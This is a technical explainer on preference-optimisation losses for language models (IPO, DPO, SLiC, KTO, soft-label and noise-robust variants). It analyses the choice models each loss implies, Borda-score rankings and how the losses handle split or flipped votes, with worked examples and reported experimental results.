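Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrate the support condition with an example in which the reference policy gives three responses equal probability and μ never samples the third. The loss then fixes the ratio between the first two responses' probabilities but allows the third to have any probability. A language model gives some probability to every possible text, but a dataset contains only a tiny fraction of them. With both IPO and DPO, the probability of nearly every text after training therefore depends on how the network generalises.

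Datasets that pair one model's output with another's break the sampling condition, and so do datasets that leave some pairs out. In the earlier cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. When all pairs are equally common, every Borda score is 0.5, and IPO, like DPO, leaves a uniform reference policy unchanged. When the dataset lacks the pair of C and A, IPO fits the other two pairs exactly, with a margin of 0.4/τ each. These add up to a margin of 0.8/τ for A over C, even though C beats A. Bounding the target reduces this error but does not remove it. At τ = 0.25, IPO's policy answers A 80% of the time and C 3%, compared with 89% and 1% for DPO at the comparable setting, β = 1.

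### Experiments on small problems

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on bandit problems, in which a policy chooses from a short list of responses without a prompt. They left language models to later work.

In the three-response problem where DPO put all its probability on the winner, IPO's policy stayed closer to the uniform reference as τ rose, with little variation across ten random seeds. According to the closed form, the policy should approach probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23% at τ = 1, and 96% for the winner at τ = 0.1. In the problem with a response that never wins, IPO lowered that response's probability only gradually as the penalty weakened.

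A larger test used 1,000 responses between which annotators were indifferent, so every true preference probability was 1/2 and the best policy was the uniform reference itself. The dataset had 1,000 comparisons, each with a random winner. A response appears about twice on average in such a dataset, and simple probability suggests that some 230 responses lose every comparison they enter and a similar number win every one. DPO fitted this noise. Its policy concentrated on a few lucky responses, and the probabilities of unlucky ones fell as low as e^(−57), with τ making little difference. IPO's policy was also far from uniform when τ was small, but a larger τ brought it close. In a version with 100 responses and between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, both methods approached the correct policy as data accumulated, and IPO needed far fewer comparisons than DPO.

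These results confirm that τ controls how far IPO moves from the reference policy in a way it does not for DPO. They are weak evidence that IPO learns better, because the reference policy is already the right answer in the indifference problems, so a method that ignored the data would have scored perfectly on them.

Their remaining experiment gives the methods something to learn. It has four responses with these probabilities that the row beats the column:

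| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 | Borda score, uniform μ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| y2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| y3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| y4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The first three responses form a cycle, and y4 beats each of them. The paper reports that at τ = 0.1, IPO picked y4 and DPO picked y1. It attributes DPO's choice to the 0.99 skewing the result in favour of y1.

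That explanation is hard to reconcile with the mathematics. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that fitting the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda scores, even when the model is false. The reason is that maximum likelihood matches each response's expected wins to its observed wins, so DPO's implied rewards r satisfy, for every response y,

average over y' from μ of σ(r(y) − r(y')) = B(y).

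The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a higher Borda score always means a higher implied reward. If pairs are drawn evenly from this table, DPO should also rank y4 first. The log-odds objective would too, since y4's log-odds against the other three responses sum to 3.30, while y1's sum to 2.40. The preferences in the table could not have produced the reported result on their own, but an uneven sample of pairs could have.

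More generally, when the pairs are independent draws from μ and the DPO loss has a finite minimum, DPO and IPO promote responses in the same order relative to the reference policy. That order depends on which responses the developer samples. Choosing IPO over DPO changes the size of the margins but not the order.

### Which opponents count

A Borda score is an average over opponents, so it changes when the opponents change. Suppose that A beats B and C with probability 0.6 each, and that B always beats C. A is the Condorcet winner, the response preferred to every other with probability above one half. Counting a response's comparison with itself as an even split, its Borda score under uniform μ is

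- A: (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.567
- B: (0.4 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.633
- C: (0.4 + 0 + 0.5)/3 = 0.300

With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, IPO answers B 65% of the time and A 33%, although most annotators prefer A to B. If the developer samples from a better model, with μ = (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), and the annotators' preferences stay the same, A scores 0.555 and B scores 0.505, so the policy answers A 61% of the time and B 37%. In general, A's score exceeds B's by 0.1 − 0.5·μ(C), so A comes first only if C makes up less than a fifth of the samples. The ranking of A and B depends on how often C, the worst response, is sampled, because B's only advantage over A is that it beats C more reliably.

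*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any fixed μ, there are preferences under which IPO fails to rank the Condorcet winner first. With three or more responses, there are preferences without cycles under which changing μ can move the best response to any position from first to second-last. For some preferences without cycles, no μ that includes every response makes IPO reproduce the annotators' order.

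They also prove that whenever a Condorcet winner exists, some μ puts it first. Concentrating μ on the winner is enough, because the winner then scores about 1/2 against copies of itself and every other response scores less. Choosing μ this way requires already knowing the winner, but sampling from a model that often produces good responses brings μ closer to this choice. Online versions of IPO, which collect comparisons between responses from the model being trained, change μ as the model changes.

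The order does not depend on μ if preferences are strongly transitive. This means that whenever y usually beats y' and y' usually beats y'', y beats y'' at least as often as y beats y' and at least as often as y' beats y''. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models both satisfy this condition. The example above violates it because A usually beats B and B always beats C, but A beats C only 60% of the time.

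Even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly, μ still affects the size of IPO's margins. Suppose A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 5 higher than C's. If 90% of the samples are C and the rest are split between A and B, IPO at τ = 0.1 gives A a margin of 0.27 over B. If only 10% are C, the margin is 2.08. When C dominates the samples, A and B both win nearly every comparison, so their Borda scores barely differ. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for strongly transitive preferences. They show that shifting μ towards higher-ranked responses widens the gap between two responses that meet a further condition. With enough data, DPO would recover the reward gap of 1 between A and B from either set of samples, because the Bradley–Terry assumption lets it separate the quality of a response from the quality of its opponents.

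### The price of compression

When the Bradley–Terry model is true, IPO also discards information about strong preferences. Two pairs with reward gaps of 4.6 and 9.2 have preference probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999. At τ = 0.1, IPO gives them margins of 4.90 and 5.00.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes the effect for single comparisons. Every comparison has the same target, an implied reward gap of 1/2, so the loss amplifies pairs whose true gap is smaller and dampens pairs whose true gap is larger. With many labels per pair, the amplification disappears because opposing labels reduce the margin to (2p − 1)/(2τ). The loss still dampens strong preferences, however many labels the developer collects.

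In the two-response case, IPO gives a unanimous preference exactly five times the margin of a 60–40 preference at any value of τ, because τ scales both equally. If all annotators reject a dangerous response, IPO at τ = 0.1 still leaves it with a probability of about 1 in 149, starting from an even split. A developer could lower τ to make that response rarer, but the policy would also become more one-sided about matters of taste. DPO separates strong and weak preferences more sharply, giving a 99% preference about 11 times the margin of a 60% one.

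IPO's target margin is measured from the reference policy. If the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 10 higher than the chosen one, a margin of 5 brings the loss to zero with the rejected response still ahead by 5. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) makes this point and finds that real reference models can be strongly biased towards dispreferred responses. DPO can also leave such a pair in the wrong order if training stops early, but for IPO the wrong order can be the exact optimum. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that any loss with a finite target margin leaves the policy dependent on the reference in this way. Whether that is a fault depends on what the reference is for. A developer who trusts it wants the policy to stay close to it, and IPO bounds the margin for that reason.

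### Win rate as the goal

Calling the compression a loss of information assumes that the reward measures something a developer wants to maximise. A developer might instead want to maximise the win rate itself, which is how often people choose the model's responses. In that case, moving from 0.99 to 0.9999 is worth very little, since it gains only about one comparison in a hundred.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give this position a formal basis. They ask which ways of scoring a model rely on preference data alone, and impose two requirements. When the model and its opponent each give one fixed response, the score must increase with the probability that the model's response wins. When responses, prompts or opponents vary, the score must be an average weighted by how often each occurs. The only scores that satisfy both are averages of h(p(y ≻ y')), where h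 (here a function, not the margin) is strictly increasing. Setting h to the identity gives the ordinary win rate, which is IPO's objective without the KL penalty.

The log-odds also belong to this family. The theorem therefore supports win rate as a legitimate goal, but not as the only one, and choosing the identity over the log-odds still requires judging how much near-certain wins should count. That judgment matters less when Bradley–Terry holds. Zhang and Ranganath show that, without a penalty, every increasing h then has the same optimum, whatever the opponents, because the highest-reward response is the best one against all of them. Under Bradley–Terry, the choice between log-odds and win rate therefore affects only how the policy trades improvement against distance from the reference.

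They also compared the identity, logarithm and log-odds versions by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on each, using reinforcement learning. They used two datasets, four penalty weights and three ways of estimating preferences, and a separate model judged the results. No version was consistently better. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the best identity run beat the starting model 69.9% of the time and the best log-odds run 70.5%. On the OpenAssistant dataset, both reached 66.7%. How well a run had minimised its training loss predicted its win rate better than the choice of objective did. The models were small, and picking the best of twelve settings inflates every version's win rate, but the experiment gives no sign that the bounded objective by itself produces a model that people would prefer.

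IPO as developers usually run it optimises the win rate even less directly, because it measures its squared error on a fixed set of comparisons. A policy can bring its margins on those pairs closer to the target while moving probability towards worse responses outside the dataset, which improves the loss but lowers the win rate. Zhang and Ranganath find this weakness in DPO and related offline losses, including IPO, and recommend choosing among saved versions of a model by measured win rate instead of by the loss.

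## What model of human choice does each preference loss imply?

DPO and IPO apply different loss functions to the same quantity, the margin between the chosen and the rejected response. Many later methods change the function again. Each function implies a model of human choice, because it has an optimal margin for each split of the votes and so relates margins to preference probabilities. This holds whether the method's designers began with an account of how people choose or said they didn't need one.

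### From a loss to a choice model

Let u be the scaled margin, which in DPO is the implied reward gap βh, and let f(u) be the loss on one recorded choice. If a share p of annotators prefers y to y', the average loss on the pair is

p·f(u) + (1−p)·f(−u).

At the minimum its derivative is zero, so p·f'(u) = (1−p)·f'(−u). Solving for p gives

p(u) = f'(−u) / (f'(u) + f'(−u)).

This is the preference probability for which a margin of u is optimal. For DPO's logistic loss, f'(u) = −σ(−u), the denominator is −1, and p(u) = σ(u), which is the Bradley–Terry model. For a squared error with target c, f'(u) = 2(u − c), the denominator is −4c, and p(u) = (u + c)/(2c), which is linear in u and a valid probability only for margins between −c and c.

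*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats preference training as a classification problem in which the model predicts which of two responses the annotator chose. Any convex classification loss that slopes downwards at zero can then replace DPO's loss. The paper lists six losses, including three that earlier preference methods used. The table applies the formula to each loss and gives the optimal margin u for four preference probabilities.

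| Loss f(u) | Method | Implied p(u) | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic, log(1 + e^(−u)) | DPO | σ(u) | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 | infinite |
| Exponential, e^(−u) | none | σ(2u) | 0.20 | 1.10 | 2.30 | infinite |
| Savage, σ(−u)² | none | σ(u) | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 | infinite |
| Squared, (u − 1)² | IPO, with u = 2τh | (1 + u)/2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1 |
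| Truncated quadratic, max(0, 1 − u)² | none | (1 + u)/2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1 or more |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − u) | SLiC | majority only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |

Each implied model also assumes a distribution for the noise in the difference between two responses' scores. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry corresponds to logistic noise. The squared loss corresponds to noise that is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, so the response with the higher reward is always chosen when the gap exceeds 1. The hinge loss corresponds to noise that is either −1 or 1 with equal probability, which is implausible as a model of human choice.

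Tang and colleagues attribute the differences between these losses to regularisation. They show that, near u = 0, any smooth loss in the family behaves like IPO's squared error with β multiplied by |f''(0)/f'(0)|, which is 1/2 for the logistic loss and 1 for the squared and exponential losses. This multiplier is twice the slope of the implied p(u) at an even split, so a steeper link function means stronger regularisation. When the link is steep, a small reward gap accounts for a 60% majority, and the policy moves less to fit it.

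On a summarisation task judged by a large preference model, Tang and colleagues found that all six losses reached similar peak quality, so the choice of implied model made little difference once β was tuned. The squared and truncated quadratic losses peaked at β of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. Curvature at zero cannot explain this difference on its own, since it would group the exponential loss with the squared one. Behaviour at large margins probably matters too, because the squared and truncated quadratic losses both stop raising the margin once it reaches a finite target.

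### One choice model, several losses

The logistic, exponential and Savage losses all imply Bradley–Terry, though the exponential's scale differs by a factor of two. If people's choices followed Bradley–Terry and the number of votes were unlimited, all three losses would produce the same policy after adjusting β. They differ in how much influence they give to a choice that contradicts the model's prediction.

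When the model gives the chosen response a 1% chance, the gradient of the logistic loss is twice what it is when the model predicts an even split. The gradient of the exponential loss is ten times as large, and that of the Savage loss is about a thirteenth as large. The Savage loss is the squared error between σ(u) and the label. It levels off when the prediction is badly wrong, which makes it resistant to mislabelled pairs but slow to correct real mistakes. Tang and colleagues list it as convex, but it is concave for margins below −0.69.

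These weights also affect the fitted rewards when Bradley–Terry is false. Suppose that A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time, but A beats C only 60% of the time. No set of rewards reproduces all three numbers. If the three pairs are equally common, the logistic loss gives rewards under which A beats B 68% of the time and A beats C 82% of the time. The exponential loss gives 67% and 80%, and the Savage loss gives 76% and 91%. So when the data don't fit Bradley–Terry, DPO's result depends on its use of the likelihood as well as on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

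Other losses imply models with heavier tails than Bradley–Terry. The Matushita loss, (√(u² + μ²) − u)/2, implies

p(u) = ½·(1 + u/√(u² + μ²)).

With μ = 2, this link agrees with the logistic link near an even split, but its optimal reward gap is 9.8 instead of 4.6 for a 99% majority, and 100 instead of 9.2 for a 99.99% majority. Dropping Bradley–Terry can therefore make the growth of reward gaps worse.

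### The hinge loss

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, brought the hinge loss to human preferences a few months before IPO. Their loss on a comparison is

max(0, δ − log π(y) + log π(y')),

with δ = 1, plus a term that raises the probability of a good summary so that the model stays near its starting point. The pair stops contributing once the chosen summary is e times as probable as the rejected one. The reference policy does not appear in the margin. If the starting model favours the rejected response by 10 in log-probability, SLiC keeps pushing until the chosen response leads by 1, whereas IPO's optimum can leave the pair in the wrong order. Tang and colleagues' version measures the margin from the reference policy, so it loses this property.

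Training was unstable even with a bounded margin. When Zhao and colleagues trained directly on a dataset of human comparisons, the loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer. They suspected that the summaries in the dataset, which came from other models, were too unlike their own model's. Training became stable when they sampled summaries from their own model and used a second model, trained on the human choices, to pick the better ones.

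When a fraction p of annotators, more than half, prefer one response in a pair, and u is the model's margin in favor of that response, the average hinge loss is 1 − (2p − 1)u for u between −1 and 1. The loss falls until u = 1 and then rises, unless the annotators are unanimous. A 51% majority and a 99% majority therefore lead to the same margin, which shows which response most annotators prefer but not how large the majority is.

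Even that guarantee can fail when several pairs share responses. Suppose that Bradley–Terry holds exactly, that A beats B 54% of the time and C 90% of the time, and that B beats C 88% of the time. If the three pairs are equally common, the hinge loss is lowest when A and B have equal rewards and C's reward is 1 lower. Raising A above B would slightly reduce the loss on their own pair, but it would also push the gap between A and C past 1, where the 10% of votes for C would increase the loss by more than that reduction. Tang and colleagues cite a theorem that convex losses of this kind recover the sign of every preference, but the theorem applies to a model that scores each pair separately. They only conjecture that some of these results carry over to a model with one reward per response when Bradley–Terry is roughly right.

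*Cal-DPO* (2024) claims that SLiC and IPO have a potential advantage over DPO because they do not require Bradley–Terry preferences. However, a developer can minimise any of the three losses on any data, and DPO's minimum is still meaningful when Bradley–Terry is false, since it orders responses by Borda score if the pairs are independent draws from μ. If the choice model is true, the developer can also read each pair's preference probability from its margin. IPO's margins allow this only if the linear model holds, and it breaks easily. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the linear model gives A a 110% chance of beating C. IPO can do without the linear model because Borda scores are its stated goal, but SLiC's hinge loss has no such goal.

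### KTO and prospect theory

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, set out to build the loss from psychology. Their source is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain how people choose between gambles. In the theory, people judge an outcome z as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point z₀, and its value to them is

(z − z₀)^α for a gain, and −λ·(z₀ − z)^α for a loss.

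Kahneman and Tversky asked people what certain sum they would accept in place of a gamble, and found median values of 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ. An α below 1 means each further dollar matters less, and a λ above 1 means losses weigh more than gains. At the median values, winning $100 is worth 57.5 and losing $100 is worth −129.5. The full theory also describes how people distort probabilities, which KTO leaves out because annotators do not see a language model's probabilities.

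Ethayarajh and colleagues show that DPO already has roughly this form. The chosen response's log-ratio is the outcome, the rejected response supplies the reference point, and log σ is the value function. KTO changes all the parts. It learns from single responses that someone has labelled desirable or undesirable, with no need for a second response to the same prompt. The outcome is r = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and the reference point is KL(π ‖ π_ref), the average of r over the model's own responses. A logistic curve replaces the power function, which made training numerically unstable. The loss on a response is

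λ_D·(1 − σ(β(r − z₀))) if it is desirable, and λ_U·(1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))) if it is undesirable.

The reference point z₀ discourages changes that make a desirable response more likely but also move the model far from the reference policy in general. Such changes raise z₀ along with r, so the loss barely improves. Computing z₀ exactly would require sampling from the model at every step, so KTO estimates it. It pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to another prompt, averages the log-ratios and replaces a negative average with zero. KTO treats the result as a constant when computing gradients.

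Labels on single responses contain information that comparisons lack. Under Bradley–Terry, two responses with rewards of 1 and 0 produce the same choice probabilities as two with rewards of 5 and 4, although a user might reject both responses in the first pair and accept both in the second. Single-response labels are also cheaper to collect, and a dataset doesn't need equal numbers of desirable and undesirable ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable responses from a dataset, raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate, and still trained a better 7-billion-parameter model than they got with DPO.

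For most of its experiments, "KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" splits existing comparisons, labelling each winner desirable and each loser undesirable. The paper calls this naive, and it does wrongly label a good response undesirable when it lost to a better one. With these labels, a response's share of desirable labels is its share of wins, which is again a Borda score.

### What KTO does with a split vote

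Suppose that a share q of the labels on a response are desirable, and write z = β(r − z₀). With z₀ held fixed, the average loss is a constant plus

[(1−q)·λ_U − q·λ_D]·σ(z).

The bracket does not depend on z, so the loss has no minimum at any finite z unless the bracket is zero. If q exceeds λ_U/(λ_U + λ_D), the loss keeps falling as z increases, and if q is below that threshold, the loss keeps falling as z decreases. The threshold is 50% with equal weights and would be 69% with Kahneman and Tversky's ratio of 2.25 to 1 for λ_U to λ_D.

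The loss 1 − σ(u) has the same slope at u and −u, so when it is applied to comparisons, the formula again gives p(u) = 1/2 at every finite margin. Taken literally, this models annotators who choose by coin toss, and no finite reward gap can explain a majority preference. The loss is the absolute error between σ(u) and the label. Squaring it gives the Savage loss, which implies the Bradley–Terry model.

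During training, z₀ changes with the policy, but the updates still have no stopping point. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that for two responses with contradictory labels and equal weights, each KTO update raises the odds of the majority's response. The derivative in their proof is non-zero at every finite margin, so with enough training the policy would almost always give that response, whether 51% or 99% of annotators preferred it. DPO has this problem only when the labels are unanimous.

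KTO's gradient is proportional to σ(z)·(1 − σ(z)), which falls to under 3% of its peak once z reaches 5 or −5. The model therefore learns little from responses that it already handles well or gets badly wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues see a benefit in the second case, because some of those responses are mislabeled. They also acknowledge that the ignored examples may be difficult ones that the model needs, so KTO can underfit.

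They present their result on contradictory preferences as an advantage over DPO. If a majority p prefers y_a but the reference policy favours y_b strongly enough, DPO's optimum still gives y_b more often. For example, with β = 1, p = 0.6 and a reference policy that gives y_a 25% of the time, DPO multiplies the odds of y_a by 1.5, so its optimum gives y_a 33% of the time. At β = 0.1, the reference policy would have to favour y_b by more than 58 to 1 for this to happen.

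However, the comparison is uneven because it compares where DPO stops with the direction in which KTO moves, and DPO moves in the same direction. DPO stops at 33% because its objective gives weight to the reference policy, while nothing in KTO's loss makes it stop. Ethayarajh and colleagues also conclude that KTO handles intransitive feedback better, but their theorem is about disagreement over two responses, and two responses cannot form an intransitive cycle.

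### Does the curve describe annotators?

KTO's settings depart from prospect theory in several ways. The default weights are equal, so there is no loss aversion. When the numbers of desirable and undesirable labels differ, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable responses between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, which reverses the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. (They suggest the opposite for tasks such as preventing toxic output.) The weights also depend on the label, not on whether the response is above or below the reference point. The logistic curve levels off completely, whereas under prospect theory's value function a gain of $200 is worth 1.84 times a gain of $100.

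The experiments tested changes to the loss by training a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of synthetic feedback. The scores are for GSM8K (mathematics problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks).

| Version of KTO | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default, λ_D = λ_U = 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| Value function log σ, as in DPO | 42.5 | 43.2 |
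| Straight-line value function | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| Undesirable responses weighted 2 to 1 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| Desirable responses weighted 2 to 1 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The saturating curve clearly helped, but the labels did not come from people and the tests covered mathematics and reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about how people value text. Weighting undesirable responses twice as heavily as desirable ones, the setting closest to measured human loss aversion, worked much worse than the default. The curve more likely helped because it regularises training by limiting the influence of extreme examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that a value function for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text.

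Comparisons between responses cannot test whether KTO's value function describes human judgment. "KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" proves that adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged but changes the values that the function assigns if the reference point stays fixed. A test of the value function would need people's absolute judgments, such as ratings of single responses, and an independent measure of the responses' quality.

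### Can any loss go with any choice model?

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO Unchained*, argue that designers need not worry about the choice model. They start from axioms about choice that are much weaker than Bradley–Terry, and derive a utility u(y) for each response y and an increasing function F such that p(y ≻ y') = F(u(y) − u(y')). They then connect F to the theory of proper losses. A loss on a stated probability is proper if stating the true probability minimises its expected value. Logarithmic loss and squared error are proper, but absolute error is not, because someone who thinks an event is 60% likely minimises their expected loss by stating 100%.

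A proper loss for a yes-or-no event has two parts, one for when the event happens and one for when it does not. Zhou and colleagues prove that for any increasing training loss and any increasing link, there is a strictly proper loss whose first part, combined with that link, equals the training loss. (Their convention reverses the sign of the margin, so DPO's loss counts as increasing.) They conclude that any such training loss can be used with any choice model that satisfies their axioms.

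The formula for p(u) still holds despite the theorem, because preference training always puts the chosen response first and applies the same function to it, so it never uses the second part of the proper loss. When votes on a pair are split, the average loss is still p·f(u) + (1−p)·f(−u), and the formula correctly locates its minimum. The theorem and the formula agree when the two parts of the proper loss are mirror images and the link is symmetric, and in that case f determines the link.

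If annotators follow Thurstone's model and 80% of them prefer y, the optimal margin under DPO's loss is 1.39. Thurstone's normal link converts that margin into a probability of 92%, so a developer who reads the result that way overstates the majority by 12 points. Recovering 80% would also require the second part of the proper loss, which would make it a different training method. The problem is worse for the curve 1 − σ(u), which satisfies the conditions of the theorem but has no finite optimal margin on comparisons for any majority.

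Zhou and colleagues also allow annotators to abstain, so F(z) + F(−z) may be less than 1. They use this to justify SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference policy and whose loss, −log σ(u − γ), includes a fixed margin γ. With γ = 1 and two equally good responses, annotators would choose each 27% of the time and abstain 46% of the time. But ordinary preference datasets record only completed choices, so the loss is computed without the abstentions. By the formula, setting γ = 1 simply raises the optimal gap for an 80% majority from 1.39 to 2.15.

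The framework excludes IPO's original squared-error loss because that loss rises again beyond the target. It allows a truncated version, whose implied link function is a straight line cut off at 0 and 1.

### Testing the implied models on people

The logistic and normal links make nearly the same predictions about chains of preferences, but the linear link's predictions differ. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A should beat C 84% of the time under Bradley–Terry and 90% under IPO's linear model. Reliably distinguishing 84% from 90% would take several hundred votes on each pair, far more than preference datasets usually contain. The linear model is easier to reject, because it predicts a probability above 100% whenever two successive majorities both exceed 75%.

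A more general method is to estimate the link from the data. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) compares the Bradley–Terry model with an isotonic version, in which the link can be any increasing function. It uses synthetic and real-world data to measure how accurately each model predicts win probabilities and how well it ranks the items. The same comparison on annotators' choices between language-model responses would show whether assuming a logistic link makes the predictions less accurate.

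A good fit in such a test is not evidence of how people choose if the pairs satisfy Bradley–Terry by construction, as in the datasets from "good" and "bad" generators that Pukdee and colleagues describe.

One of Zhou and colleagues' axioms can be tested without assuming a particular link. Under this axiom, if A beats B at least as often as D beats E, and B beats C at least as often as E beats F, then A must beat C at least as often as D beats F. Every model with one utility per response and an increasing link satisfies this condition. If annotators' choices violate it by more than sampling error, changing the loss cannot fix the model, because the problem is the scalar reward.

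## Do soft labels from annotator votes cure the overfitting?

So far, each recorded choice has entered the loss as a label of 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the other. A soft label replaces the 1 with an estimate q of the preference probability, such as 0.7 when seven of ten annotators chose y. DPO's loss and the Bradley–Terry model stay the same. Every pair then has a finite target, as long as q lies strictly between 0 and 1. But a good q is hard to estimate, because the shortage of votes that causes much of the overfitting also makes vote shares unreliable.

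### A finite target

With a soft label, DPO's loss on a pair becomes the cross-entropy

−q·log σ(u) − (1−q)·log σ(−u),

where u = βh is the implied reward gap. This is the average DPO loss over a group of annotators with q in place of p, so its minimum is again at the log-odds, u = log(q/(1−q)). If the gap overshoots that value, the gradient pulls it back.

Listing seven votes for y and three for y' as ten separate comparisons gives the same optimum for that pair as a single label of 0.7, so raw vote shares add nothing to a dataset that already keeps every vote. They improve on the common practice of recording only the majority's choice, which turns a 7–3 vote into a label of 1. But when the vote is unanimous, the raw share is also 1 and the gap still diverges.

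Label smoothing rules out that case. Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, labels every recorded winner 1 − ε and every loser ε. With ε = 0.1, the loss for a single vote or a unanimous one is minimized at a reward gap of log(0.9/0.1) = log 9, or about 2.2. At β = 0.1, that gap still corresponds to a log-ratio margin of 22, so capping the reward gap keeps the policy near the reference only if β is also large enough.

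Smoothing also shrinks gaps that would have stayed finite without it. If 80% of a large group prefers y, the smoothed labels average 0.74, and the fitted gap is 1.05 instead of the true 1.39.

### Correcting for flipped labels

One justification for label smoothing is that annotators sometimes choose the opposite of what they want by mistake. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that smoothing leaves a bias when this happens. Suppose that 80% of annotators prefer y and that a random tenth of the labels are flipped. The flips lower the recorded share to 74%. Conservative DPO, instead of correcting this, lowers it further to 69% and fits a gap of 0.81.

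Their alternative, robust DPO, pushes the other way. Write ℓ(u) for DPO's loss, −log σ(u). The corrected loss on a recorded choice is

[(1−ε)·ℓ(u) − ε·ℓ(−u)] / (1−2ε).

This loss, averaged over random flips at rate ε, equals the DPO loss on the unflipped label. In the example, it recovers the true share of 80% and the true gap of 1.39.

If a share s of the recorded votes favours y, robust DPO behaves like cross-entropy with a soft label of (s − ε)/(1 − 2ε). For a unanimous vote and ε = 0.1, that label is 1.125, which is more than any probability can be. The loss on the pair is then 1.125·ℓ(u) − 0.125·ℓ(−u). As u grows, ℓ(u) approaches zero while ℓ(−u) grows in proportion to u, so the loss falls without limit, whereas DPO's loss levels off at zero.

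| Recorded share for y | DPO gap | Conservative DPO gap, ε = 0.1 | Robust DPO gap, ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 1.05 | 1.95 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.52 | infinite |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | infinite, loss unbounded below |
| 1 | infinite | 2.20 | infinite, loss unbounded below |

Robust DPO thus diverges on some pairs where DPO has a finite optimum, and it diverges faster on pairs where both diverge. DPO's gradient weight, σ(−u), shrinks toward zero as the gap grows. Chowdhury and colleagues show that robust DPO's weight is larger by a constant, ε/(1 − 2ε), which keeps it from shrinking to zero. In the earlier example of gradient descent on a single pair with β = 0.1, the implied gap at t = 5,000 is 4.6 under DPO and 14.5 under robust DPO with ε = 0.1. At t = 50,000, the gaps are 6.9 and 127.

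The theorem still holds, because unbiasedness only means that the loss matches DPO's loss on clean labels, and that loss also has no finite minimum when the clean labels are unanimous. The paper's error bounds assume parameters of limited size, which rules out divergence. Under those assumptions, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO would need with clean labels, or 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

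In their main experiment, a GPT-2 model learned to complete film reviews positively from 10,000 comparisons, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO had a mean reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. SLiC's hinge loss reached 0.90, ordinary DPO 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. The task suits the method unusually well because every label was equally likely to be flipped, the experimenters had removed pairs with nearly equal rewards, and a policy can hardly be too positive, so an ever-growing gap does little harm.

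Results on data without artificial flips are mixed. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, a 7-billion-parameter model improved its win rate over the starting model by 51% with robust DPO, 46% with DPO and 39% with conservative DPO. *VPO* compared the same methods on a model of that size trained on Reddit comments. Its DPO model beat the starting model 42% of the time, so training made it worse. Robust DPO scored 37% at ε = 0.1 and 40% at ε = 0.3, while conservative DPO scored 42% and 48% at the same values.

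### Geometric averaging

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) moves the soft label inside the logistic function. The method replaces the probability of each response with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, with weights q and 1 − q. After cancellation, only a factor on the margin remains:

−log σ((2q − 1)·u).

At q = 1 this is ordinary DPO. At q = 0.5 the loss is constant and the pair contributes nothing. For any q in between, the soft label affects how strongly the pair counts but doesn't set a target for the gap. The loss keeps falling as u increases, so a single pair has no finite optimum, even at q = 0.6.

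Geometric averaging slows the growth of the implied gap at first. In the one-pair example with β = 0.1, the gap at t = 500 is 2.2 for a label of 1 and 0.95 for a label of 0.6. By t = 5,000, however, the weaker preference has the larger gap, at 6.5 compared with 4.6. This happens because the scaled gap (2q − 1)·u grows roughly with the logarithm of training time, and for a label of 0.6 the actual gap u is five times the scaled one. Geometric averaging therefore depends on early stopping or shared parameters to limit the gap as much as DPO does.

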